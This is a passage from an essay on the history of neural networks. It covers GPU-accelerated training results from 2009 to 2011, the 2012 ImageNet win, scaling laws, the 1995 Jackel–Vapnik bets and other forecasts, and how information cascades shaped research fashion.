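These laws established that networks' errors fall smoothly with scale over very wide ranges, and that small runs can predict large ones. They are less useful for choosing between methods, since Banko and Brill's simple programs also had smooth curves. That choice depends on which curve is lower at the size in question. Kaplan's group made this comparison between long short-term memory networks and transformers, the newer design behind current language models. The older networks did as well on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

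Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any additional compute into larger models, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed a model with 280 billion that was trained with about the same compute on much less text. Two years later Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann's formula. They found that the formula fitted the data poorly and that its margins of error were far too narrow, but their corrected version still supported equal proportions.

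## What the GPU results of 2009 to 2011 added

Researchers needed fast training to follow a neural network's error over a wide range of sizes, and in the early 2000s training often took weeks. From about 2009, graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games, cut training time by a factor of ten or more. Networks trained on them set records for recognizing digits, photographs of toys, traffic signs and telephone speech. Anyone who still discounted neural networks at the end of 2011, a year before one won ImageNet, had these results to consider.

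### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

A game must compute the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second, and one pixel's colour rarely depends on the next pixel's. Chip makers therefore gave graphics processors (GPUs) hundreds of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instructions to different numbers at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast cores and uses much of the chip to store recent data and schedule instructions.

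Most of the work in a neural network is also simple arithmetic on many numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications per example, and none of them depends on the result of another. Backpropagation does the same multiplications in the other direction and then adjusts each weight separately. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, so the chip can process many positions at once.

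Moving data to the graphics card is slow. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found that multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, of which the calculation took only 0.5 per cent and the transfer took the rest. A neural network avoids most of this delay if its weights stay on the card and only the training examples are transferred. Large networks gain the most, because they do more arithmetic with each number transferred.

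In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard considered running SVMs, decision trees, boosting and nearest neighbour on graphics cards, but rejected them all because they read from memory too often for the cards of the time. By 2008 other researchers had trained SVMs on graphics cards, so neural networks were not the only method to benefit.

### Faster training, 2005 to 2010

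Steinkraus and Simard had worked together on the 2003 digit experiments, and their handwriting recognisers for some languages took more than three weeks to train. A patent application by the same three inventors, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, has a priority date of December 2003, so they had the idea by the end of that year.

The first gains were small. On an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra, a network with 1,000 hidden units trained 3.3 times as fast as with a basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's optimised software made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. An ATI card ran seven times as fast as the basic program but calculated with less precision. Rounding distorted the small changes to the weights, and the network ended up with about twice the error. Steinkraus and colleagues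 expected the advantage to grow because graphics processors were improving faster than CPUs.

In 2009, Raina and colleagues used an Nvidia GTX 280, a card with 240 cores, to train networks with the layer-wise method of Hinton's group. The card was 13 times as fast as a dual-core CPU on a small layer and 73 times as fast on the largest, which had 45 million weights. With that layer, the card went through a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. Their network had about 100 million weights, compared with 1.6 to 3.8 million in the published networks of this kind that they listed.

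They cited Banko and Brill's language experiments as a reason to expect large gains from more weights and more data. But they measured only speed, so their paper showed that large networks had become practical without showing that they were more accurate.

Evidence on accuracy came in 2010, when Dan Cireşan and three colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano trained an ordinary network, with no convolution and no pretraining, on MNIST. The network had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, and the program distorted the training digits afresh on every pass. A GTX 280 GPU sped up the main calculations about 40-fold, and training took nearly five days. The test error was 0.35 per cent.

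This was a record, but it beat Simard's convolutional network by only five images in 10,000, which could easily be chance. The more informative comparison is with Simard's ordinary network, which also used elastic distortions and had an error of 0.7 per cent. The new network made about 35 fewer mistakes, a difference of more than three standard errors. It had about 19 times as many weights and roughly half the error, on a data set where adding units had seemed to stop helping.

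### Toys, small photographs and traffic signs

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved on to convolutional networks and harder images in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). Training on GTX 480 and 580 cards was 10 to 60 times as fast as with an optimised CPU program. One pass through the NORB toy photographs took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. They also used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

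| Test | Test error | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| NORB toys, cluttered version | 2.53% | 2.87% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.51% | 20.40% |

Each of these margins was small. The NORB figure is an average over 100 training runs, whose error rates ranged from 1.72 to 3.69 per cent depending on the random starting weights, and the previous best was itself a neural network trained on a graphics card. The gap on CIFAR-10 is about 1.6 standard errors, and the earlier system used only one layer of learned features. In January 2011, a sceptic could reasonably have concluded that deep networks had no clear advantage on photographs.

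The results on traffic signs were much clearer. A contest at a neural network conference in 2011 used 51,840 images of German road signs in 43 classes and held back 12,630 of them for the final test. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists Cireşan's group and LeCun's at the top of that January's online round, 0.01 percentage points apart. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports the final round and a test of people on the same images.

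| Entry in the final round | Correct |
|---|---|
| Cireşan's group, 25 convolutional networks voting | 99.46% |
| Best human tester | 99.22% |
| Average human tester | 98.84% |
| LeCun's group, one convolutional network | 98.31% |
| Random forest, hand-designed features | 96.14% |
| Simple linear classifier, hand-designed features | 95.68% |

The winning networks made about 68 mistakes and the random forest about 488. In a paired test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below one in ten billion. The two convolutional entries came from separate groups, so the result was unlikely to be due to one team's luck or skill.

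The victory over people attracted more attention but meant less. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Schmidhuber, called it the first superhuman result in visual pattern recognition in a controlled contest, but the organisers pointed out that the testers saw small, blurred cut-outs in an unfamiliar setting. The comparison with the other programs was also not purely one of learning methods, because the networks learned from pixels and from shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of the images, while the forest used features that the organisers had supplied. To reach their higher accuracy, the 25 networks needed about 50 hours of training, while the linear classifier needed very little computation.

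The Lugano group also won a 2011 contest in recognising isolated handwritten Chinese characters, classifying about 92 per cent correctly across 3,755 classes. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reported records on six image collections using a single approach, with the CIFAR-10 error falling to about 11 per cent. That was a much larger improvement than the one in January 2011, and it came eight months before the ImageNet contest.

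### Telephone speech

Image specialists could still attribute the success of convolutional networks to their built-in knowledge of images. That explanation did not apply to the speech results, which came from ordinary networks with many layers. These networks scored short stretches of sound inside a conventional recogniser, a job mostly done for decades by Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves fitted to the sounds of each hidden state.

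In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used a deep network to lower the error slightly on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. Dahl et al. (2011), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, applied the idea to spoken business searches. With about 24 hours of training speech, their system made 16 per cent fewer errors than a well-tuned conventional one. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, moved to recorded telephone calls, a long-standing benchmark, and cut the share of words wrong by a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. They used more than 300 hours of speech and over 9,000 states (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011, *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription*).

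The gain was therefore twice as large with more than ten times the data. The two tasks differed, so these figures do not form a learning curve, but the increase was in the direction that supporters of neural networks had predicted.

Seide's team also tried to separate the effect of depth from that of size. On another set of telephone calls, a network with one hidden layer of about 2,000 units had a word error rate of 24.2 per cent, and one with seven such layers had 17.1 per cent. Widening the single layer to 16,000 units reduced its error rate only to 22.1 per cent. Arguments about depth had lacked such a comparison, and this one used a task that speech researchers had chosen themselves. Pretraining made little difference here, as seven layers trained from random weights reached 17.4 per cent.

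### Was compute the only thing that had changed?

Together these results suggested that a lack of compute was what had held neural networks back, since backpropagation was 25 years old, computers had become much faster, and the errors had fallen. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress.

The methods were mostly old, at least in Lugano. Cireşan and colleagues used an S-shaped activation function from the 1998 Bell Labs paper rather than rectified units, along with small random starting weights and the elastic distortions of 2003. Their main departure from LeNet was max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a filter's output. Other researchers had used it since the early 1990s. LeCun's traffic-sign network used a newer activation function but finished second to a network without one.

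The errors had not fallen because of bigger networks alone, however. Cireşan and colleagues published a rare set of controlled runs on CIFAR-10 that makes this clear:

| Shifted copies of the images | Filters per layer | Test error | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100 | 28.87% | 93 seconds |
| Yes | 100 | 20.26% | 111 seconds |
| Yes | 300 | 19.51% | 532 seconds |
| Yes | 400 | 19.54% | 875 seconds |

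Shifting the training images by up to 5 per cent cut the error by 8.6 percentage points and made each pass only a fifth longer. Tripling the number of filters cut it by another 0.75 points but took almost five times as long. Increasing the number to 400 brought no further improvement, similar to what Simard's team had found with digits in 2003.

Hand design also helped on NORB. A pair of fixed filters that bring out contrast cut the error from 7.86 to 3.94 per cent without shifted training images, and from 4.71 to 2.53 per cent with them. The paper's abstract emphasises that the feature extractors are learned rather than designed. That is true of its MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, but its best NORB result used the fixed filters.

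The effects of distortion and compute are hard to separate, though, because distorted copies help only if the experimenter has enough compute to train on them. On MNIST, a full run made 500 passes through the training set with new distortions each time, so it covered about 30 million different images. An experimenter with a slow computer could have known about distortion and still gained less from it.

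The choice of benchmark also favoured the networks. Digits and road signs are flat, centred and made to be easy to tell apart, and a shifted or slightly stretched 7 is still a 7. Cireşan and colleagues found that rotating, scaling and elastically distorting the training images made results worse on the three-dimensional toys. The telephone speech results are better evidence against this objection than any of the image results, because nobody had designed the task to suit neural networks and speech companies had spent years trying to do better at it.

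Limited compute had held neural networks back, but so had a shortage of labelled data, and a few known techniques mattered as much as network size.

### Rerunning a network from 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who had led artificial intelligence at Tesla, tried to measure these contributions directly by rebuilding the zip-code network that LeCun's group published in 1989. The network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 digits. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation and misread 5.0 per cent of the test digits when it had to classify all of them. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.09 per cent. The original digits seem to have been lost, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size, which may account for some of the difference in error.

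He then changed one thing after another while keeping the network the same size.

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 4.09% |
| Modern measure of error and modern weight updates | 3.59% |
| Also shifting the images by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and rectified units | 1.59% |
| Faithful copy, but 50,000 training digits | 2.74% |
| All the modern techniques and 50,000 digits | 1.25% |

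Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, which makes a network less likely to overfit. Together the techniques removed about 60 per cent of the errors. Training on seven times as much data alone removed a third, and combining the extra data with the techniques removed about 70 per cent. Extra passes through the original data, with nothing else changed, gave no substantial improvement. On this evidence, a faster computer would have been of little use to LeCun's group in 1989 unless they had also used it to train a larger network, and Karpathy did not try a larger network.

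Only the large differences in the table are reliable. The step from 4.09 to 3.59 per cent is a difference of ten mistakes on 2,007 test images, which is less than one standard error, and Karpathy had no separate data for choosing his changes.

Compute becomes a constraint again once the extra training is counted. The modern techniques needed almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation. The run on 50,000 digits made 100 passes, processing about 30 times as many examples as the original run, and would have taken three months on the same machine. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make any further progress.

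Researchers have since measured the effect of better techniques on a much larger scale. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated in 2020 that a 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than the 2012 ImageNet winner to reach the same accuracy, while cheaper hardware would have cut the cost only elevenfold over the same years. For language models, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a wide margin of error.

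But the benefit of a better method can depend on the amount of compute. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in language models one by one at a small scale and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. Much of the rest seemed to come from methods, above all the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. A researcher comparing designs on small runs in the 1990s would have missed such an advantage, just as a comparison at a single training size can miss a crossover.

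### ImageNet, October 2012

The result that settled opinion came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton combined all of these methods in one convolutional network. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and it trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. The network used dropout and rectified units, which had learned several times as fast as the older S-shaped units in a trial on CIFAR-10. The team also enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored images. Each program could name five categories per photograph, and its answer counted as wrong only if all five were wrong.

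The winning error in 2012 was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 for the next team. Rival methods had lowered the winning error from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 in 2011. The 15.3 per cent came from combining the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained first on additional ImageNet photographs. Without the extra photographs, five networks together had an error of 16.4 per cent and a single network had 18.2, and either would still have won.

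Vision researchers had been wary enough a few months earlier that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group, but this result persuaded people whom the results on digits and traffic signs had not. The photographs were cluttered and varied, the organisers kept the test labels hidden, and computer vision researchers regarded the contest as their own. The margin was about 60 standard errors on 100,000 test images, whereas the records on MNIST had been decided by a handful of digits.

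It showed that a large network kept improving when it had enough varied photographs to learn from, which no one had been able to test properly before. It did not show that an algorithm from the 1980s needed only faster chips, since dropout was new and rectified units had caught on only in the previous few years.

### How much earlier, and at what cost?

One researcher with one computer could have produced the digit result years sooner. In Cireşan's 2010 experiments, a network with 1.3 million weights reached 0.49 per cent error after 23 hours on a graphics card. A CPU, at one fortieth of the speed, would have needed about 39 days, and a 2004 machine, if it was half as fast as that CPU, would have needed less than three months. But nobody in 2004 knew which settings would work, and trying ten combinations would have taken two years. The resulting ordinary network would still have been slightly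 worse than Simard's convolutional one, so it would have changed few minds.

For photographs, the labels came first. ImageNet appeared in 2009, after paid online workers had sorted its pictures, and the contest's training set dates from 2010. If each GTX 580 was 60 times as fast as a CPU, as on the largest Lugano networks, the winning network would have taken a single CPU almost two years to train. Hernandez and Brown estimated that later methods needed 44 times less compute, which would have cut this to about two weeks. But researchers found those methods by running many experiments on fast hardware, so finding them by 2010 would have required fast hardware too.

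Large CPU clusters were another way to get more compute. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections that Google trained for three days on 16,000 CPU cores, or about 130 years of work for one core. A large company could have paid for a smaller version several years earlier if it had thought the attempt worthwhile. A university group could realistically have achieved an ImageNet result in about 2010, two years before one did.

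### What a reader could have concluded in 2011

By the autumn of 2011, a careful reader knew that deep networks had beaten the best rival methods on traffic signs and telephone speech, by margins far too large to be chance. The results came from different laboratories, and the gains had grown with more data and larger networks. That was enough to conclude that networks were the strongest method for raw images and sound when labelled examples were plentiful. Cireşan and colleagues had said nearly the same in January, judging their networks the best image recognisers available, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

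The GPU results were not enough to predict the ImageNet result of October 2012. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark closest to ordinary photographs, neural networks' published lead over a shallow method was still less than a percentage point, and SVMs had just won ImageNet for the second time. A reader could reasonably have given a neural network an even chance or less of winning the next contest.

By then, though, it had become much easier to test large neural networks on photographs. A sceptic in 1998 had no large set of labelled photographs and no computer that could have trained a large network on them. In 2011 researchers had the photographs, and two suitable graphics cards cost about a thousand dollars. The remaining obstacle was skill, which several groups had. After that, doubting neural networks was still defensible as a guess, but it was a poor reason for a well-equipped vision laboratory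 not to run the experiment.

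## What each side predicted and staked

At the end of 2011, predicting that neural networks would lose the next ImageNet contest was still defensible. People on both sides had been making predictions about neural networks since the early 1990s. Those predictions are evidence of how well the people who made them understood neural networks, but only if someone can check them.

A scorable forecast needs a claim, a deadline, and a test of whether the claim came true. "A neural network will win ImageNet by the end of 2012" has all three. "Researchers will accept neural networks one day" has no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong. A forecaster can also be right about what happens but wrong about why. Someone who said in 1990 that neural networks would lead the field by 2000, because engineers would build chips modelled on the brain, would have been right that they would eventually lead but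 wrong about the date and the reason.

### The bets of 1995

Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik bet against each other in 1995, making two forecasts that could be checked. Jackel headed the Bell Labs department where LeCun developed convolutional networks and Vapnik worked on SVMs. Hinton described the terms in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture in his 2012 online course, and LeCun was reportedly the witness.

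By Hinton's account, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, explaining why large neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would win anyway if he found the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks of that kind.

Hinton judged that Jackel and Vapnik were both wrong, and on these terms each lost one bet. Jackel lost the bet about theory because Bartlett's 1997 theorem was a start on the theory he wanted but not a full explanation. Vapnik lost the bet about use because Simard's team at Microsoft was training networks in 2003, and LeCun had gone back to them by then. Hinton also noted that psychologists and credit card fraud detection companies had kept using backpropagation after most machine learning researchers gave it up.

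The word "nobody" made Vapnik's second bet very hard to win, since a single user would make him lose. If he had bet that most serious machine learning researchers would stop using such networks, he would have won easily. Hinton thought they had stopped by the late 1990s.

We can infer little from the stakes about how confident the two men were. At even odds, a bettor who cares only about winning should accept if the chance of winning is above one half. Suppose Jackel thought that if anyone found the theory, there was a one-in-four chance it would be Vapnik. Jackel would then have needed a probability above two thirds that someone would find it by 2000, because 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. He may have been that confident, or he may have accepted a lower chance of winning because the stake was only a dinner.

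In 2005 nobody had a satisfactory theory of large neural networks, and people were still using them successfully. Vapnik was right that the theory would not arrive, but this did not help him predict what people would use.

Neither bet, as Hinton reported it, mentioned computing power, though his own explanation of the networks' decline did. In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides for the same course, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks that were too small and started from badly chosen weights. The first two figures are about right. Karpathy's laptop trained a copy of LeCun's 1989 network in 90 seconds instead of three days, about 2,900 times as fast. ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs were about 165 times as many as LeCun's 7,291 digits.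 But Hinton gave this explanation in 2012, after the GPU results, so it does not count as a forecast.

He still recommended an SVM or a Gaussian process over an ordinary neural network for problems with fewer than about 100 measurements per case, a lot of noise and a simple underlying pattern. He thought networks were the better choice for images and sound, which have many more measurements and a structure too complicated for a simple model. Someone who had bet on SVMs for credit records and on neural networks for photographs would have done well.

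### What supporters expected

Olazaran (1993), a sociological study of the controversies over neural networks, recorded that researchers expected considerable success in tasks that were hard to program with explicit rules, such as pattern and speech recognition. They were right about both tasks and seem to have been right about the reason, since the networks succeeded by learning from examples what nobody could write down as rules. But the prediction had no date, and deep networks did not clearly beat the established speech recognisers until about 2011. A company that invested on the strength of it in 1993 could have lost money for 18 years.

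Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did give a date. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and that affordable machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. He was close, although the units are not quite the same: by 2022 shops were selling a graphics card for games that could do about 80 trillion simple operations a second. He also argued that artificial intelligence had progressed slowly partly because researchers' computers had been too weak, much the same explanation that Hinton gave 14 years later. But his forecast was about hardware, and someone who believed it could have expected faster computers to help any method.

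At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company DeepMind, repeated an earlier forecast of when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive. He gave a probability distribution in which 2025 was the most likely year and 2028 was the average. This was more precise than almost any other prediction from the period, but it is hard to test because people disagree about what would count as human-level.

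Paul Werbos described a form of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis and was still defending neural networks in 2007. In slides for a neural network conference, Werbos (2007) wrote that he wanted to find the model most likely to be true, given the data. He attributed to Vapnik the view that someone who wants money, not truth, should pick whichever model would have earned the most in the past. Werbos also proposed that model family f is more powerful than family g if every model in g is close to some model in f, but not the other way round. This rule suggests that a richer family should perform better once there is enough data. But it does not include how much data is enough or when people would have it, so it cannot be scored as a forecast.

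LeCun, Hinton and Bengio expected to win in the end. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun joked with the other two that other researchers would someday accept their "deep learning conspiracy", without saying when. They underestimated how successful it would be. LeCun told Mitchell that the revival took about ten years and succeeded "beyond our wildest dreams".

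### What sceptics expected

Sceptics' predictions were no more precise. In 1994 Bienenstock and Geman all but ruled out learning to recognise objects in photographs from realistic training sets, but they didn't say how long this would hold. Their claim was right for the data of their time, but results on ImageNet refuted it 18 years later.

Breiman called networks trained with backpropagation the current "panacea". The word suggests he thought people expected too much of them, but it isn't a specific prediction.

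In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, was clearly unimpressed by neural networks but did not predict that they would fail. He remarked that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, but he defined "failing" as not yet succeeding and added that he did not think the fact supported any particular conclusion. His main complaint was that people were still presenting an old idea as revolutionary. The later successes of neural networks therefore do not refute the post, though he is sometimes counted among the sceptics who got it wrong.

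Vapnik still objected to neural networks after the evidence about their practical usefulness had changed. At a meeting in 2015, according to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), he criticised deep learning for its ad hoc approach and still saw an element of brute force in it. By then his objection was about how researchers ought to work, so no amount of practical success could have refuted it.

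The table scores the statements that were definite enough to judge at least in part.

| Forecast | What happened | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks will do well at pattern and speech recognition (researchers in Olazaran, 1993) | Right | None given | Right |
| Learning to recognise objects in photographs is nearly impossible with realistic training sets (Bienenstock and Geman, 1994) | Wrong | None given | Partly right |
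| A theory will explain large networks by 2000 (Jackel, 1995) | Wrong | Missed | Not reported |
| No theory will explain them by 2000 (Vapnik, 1995) | Right | Met | Not reported |
| Nobody will use them by 2005 (Vapnik, 1995) | Wrong | Missed | Not reported |
| Affordable computers will match the brain's speed in the 2020s (Moravec, 1998) | Roughly right | Met | Right |
| Deep networks will succeed once researchers pretrain them without labels (Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, from 2006) | Right about success | None given | Partly wrong |

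Supporters were somewhat better than sceptics at predicting direction. But seven forecasts are far too few to rank the two sides, especially as three come from one pair of bets.

### Supporters who stopped

How people spent their own time is also evidence of what they believed, and it is often more reliable than what they said. Hinton recalled that he, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and abandoned it. He tried again in 1985 and found it worked well. So the inventors themselves dismissed the method for about four years because of a single failure. Norvig's group at Berkeley gave up after a similar experience, and it's hard to blame the students for making the same mistake as the inventors.

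LeCun stopped working on neural networks for longer, from about 1996 to 2002. He told Mitchell that he was "kind of depressed" when AT&T's break-up ended the cheque project. When he became head of a research department, he decided that the department would not work on neural networks or machine learning. He wrote on *Yann LeCun's Home Page* that his main topic until he left AT&T was DjVu, a format that made colour scans of documents five to ten times smaller than the usual formats did. He returned to neural networks at a research institute in Princeton.

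He had not quite stopped working on neural networks. The long paper on cheque reading, which took two years to write, and *Efficient BackProp* both came out in 1998. But in 1999 an outsider would have seen the best-known builder of convolutional networks working on image compression, and could reasonably have concluded that he had lost faith in them.

That conclusion would have been wrong, because his employer's break-up would probably have pushed him out of the subject whether he believed in it or not. His leaving is therefore almost no evidence of what he believed. But if the person who knew the method's strengths best could find a better use for six years, a doctoral student in 1998 was not foolish to choose kernel methods as a career.

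### Right for a partly wrong reason

When LeCun, Hinton and Bengio revived neural networks after 2006, they staked much of the effort on pretraining each layer without labels. According to LeCun's home page, his laboratory concentrated on unsupervised methods for learning several layers of features.

In his 2012 course, Hinton still criticised backpropagation for needing labels when almost all data had none, for being very slow in networks with many hidden layers, and for getting stuck in poor solutions. He still proposed learning from unlabelled data first, an idea he and his colleagues summed up in the slogan "If you want to do computer vision, first learn computer graphics."

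The network that won ImageNet that autumn came from Hinton's group and was trained from random weights, using only labeled images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to simplify their experiments, although they expected it to help. Their win confirmed that deep networks could succeed, but it also showed that pretraining, the main reason they had given for expecting this, was not necessary.

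The researchers who backed neural networks were right mostly for the reasons they gave. They held that a machine should learn its own features, that several layers of features were better than one, that labelled data were scarce, and that each layer needed separate training first. Results on ImageNet supported the first two claims. The third proved correct later in a different field, language modelling, where the leading models since 2018 have learned mainly by predicting words in unlabelled text. The fourth turned out to be wrong.

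How much should success raise trust in a forecaster whose reason was partly wrong? In an invented example, 30 per cent of the people who champion an unpopular method really understand it, and the rest are merely loyal. Those who understand turn out to be right 80 per cent of the time, and the loyal ones 40 per cent, because some unpopular methods do succeed. When a champion turns out to be right, the probability that they understood the method becomes

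(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

Suppose it then emerges that part of their reason was wrong, which happens to 30 per cent of the successful champions who understand and 60 per cent of those who are loyal:

(0.24 × 0.3) / (0.24 × 0.3 + 0.28 × 0.6) = 0.30

With these numbers, the faulty reason exactly cancels what the success had added. With other numbers it would cancel more or less, and it would cancel nothing if champions who understand a method are just as likely to get a detail wrong as those who don't. This is plausible for people doing research at the edge of what anyone knows. So it makes sense to trust Hinton, LeCun and Bengio more on learned features, where events bore them out, without trusting them as much on how to train a network.

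### Forgetting the losers

The calculation assumes that we know how often loyal supporters turn out to be wrong, but the historical record is especially poor on this. *Wanna Bet?* (2002), a Wired article introducing a foundation that organised bets about the future, said of predictions that "only the tiny fraction that have proven correct tend to be remembered".

If 100 unpopular methods each had a few determined supporters who said it would triumph within 20 years, and four did, anyone who interviewed the supporters of those four would hear only from people who ignored the fashion and were right. Someone who had dismissed all 100 methods would have been right about 96 of them but would be remembered for being wrong about the other four.

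LeCun gave an example of a failed approach that has been forgotten. When he began his doctorate in the 1980s, the structural approach was fashionable in pattern recognition. It turned an image into a string of symbols and checked whether the string obeyed a grammar, much as a compiler checks a computer program. He told Mitchell that most papers then were about it, and that it was "to some extent a giant failure". Its supporters must have made forecasts too, but Mitchell's series consists of conversations with pioneers of the methods that lasted.

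Hinton's slides have the same bias. One pairs a passage from Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook with one from John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*. Winston mocked the idea that randomness in neurons could be an advantage, and suggested that it was more likely to be the problem of "the epileptic and the drunk". Von Neumann expected the theory of computation to move closer to thermodynamics, where Ludwig Boltzmann had used probability to explain heat. Von Neumann's guess looks prescient beside the Boltzmann machines that Hinton helped to invent, but Hinton chose both passages decades later, knowing which had aged well. This selection also hurts sceptics, because few people now quote those who correctly doubted that Hopfield networks would solve the travelling salesman problem.

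Researchers could avoid the problem by recording forecasts before the results are known, but few do. In *Betting on Bets*, a column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker reported that everyone approved of scientific betting but almost nobody bet. They had printed ten predictions by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and nobody had yet bet against any of the predictions. To sample the 1990s more fairly, researchers would have to start from a list compiled without the outcome in mind, such as every paper that NIPS accepted in 1995, and score what all the authors expected.

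## Reviewing, funding and fashion

Researchers judge a method partly by how many of their colleagues use it. This is often sensible, because the colleagues may have good reasons, but it also lets a whole field reach agreement from very little evidence. By 2000 most machine learning researchers had a low opinion of neural networks. Some based this on test results and theory, and others may have followed their colleagues.

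### Information cascades

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how people who reason correctly can still follow one another into a mistake. An information cascade occurs when people can see what others chose but not why, and those choices outweigh what a newcomer knows privately.

Suppose that one of two methods, A and B, is better, and that at first nobody has a reason to favour either. Researchers choose one after another. Each has run a private trial, which points to the better method two times in three. The first researcher follows her trial. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume he still follows his own trial. The first two choices therefore reveal the results of the first two trials.

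Now suppose both chose A, and the third researcher's trial points to B. Each trial doubles the odds in its own direction, so

odds for A = 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

The third researcher should choose A and ignore his own trial. The fourth knows that the third would have chosen A whatever his trial had shown, so she learns nothing from his choice. She is in the same position as he was and also chooses A, and so does everyone after her.

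The first two trials both point to the better method with probability 4/9 and both point to the worse one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that everyone ends up following the worse method is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

If 100 researchers pooled their trials and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Someone who sees 100 people using A may think that 100 trials support it, but their choices reveal the results of only about two. Two more published trials that both favour B are enough to break the cascade, because the evidence is then balanced again and the next researcher goes by her own trial.

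Machine learning differs from this example because its researchers publish their results. Anyone could read the Bell Labs comparison of digit recognisers or the table that Simard's team published in 2003. But a student who chose a method by reading a conference programme saw mostly which methods other researchers had chosen, and some of those choices weren't based on tests of the methods. LeCun moved to image compression because of the break-up of AT&T, but onlookers could have taken the move as a verdict on neural networks. The break-up also deprived neural networks of a prominent advocate and separated him from the cheque readers, their best commercial evidence.

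Students also had a reason to choose SVMs that was unrelated to the evidence. If most reviewers know SVMs, a paper on them is easier to publish, even for a student who privately thinks neural networks are better.

### The earlier dispute over perceptrons

Neural networks had already gone out of favour once, after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. According to the usual history, the book showed that further progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argued that this verdict became official because symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and symbols, was establishing itself as a field with its own funding and authorities. Olazaran found that researchers closer to the work still interpreted the results differently, and that the official history changed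 after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

The dispute ended differently for different researchers, and Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, treated its end separately for Rosenblatt, Widrow's group at Stanford and a group at the Stanford Research Institute. LeCun told Mitchell that many researchers had kept doing the same work under new names. Widrow called his field adaptive filters, which later became essential to modems and mobile phones. Others called theirs statistical pattern recognition, which LeCun thought sounded "much more serious". If a new name was enough to make the work respectable, people had discounted it partly because of its old name.

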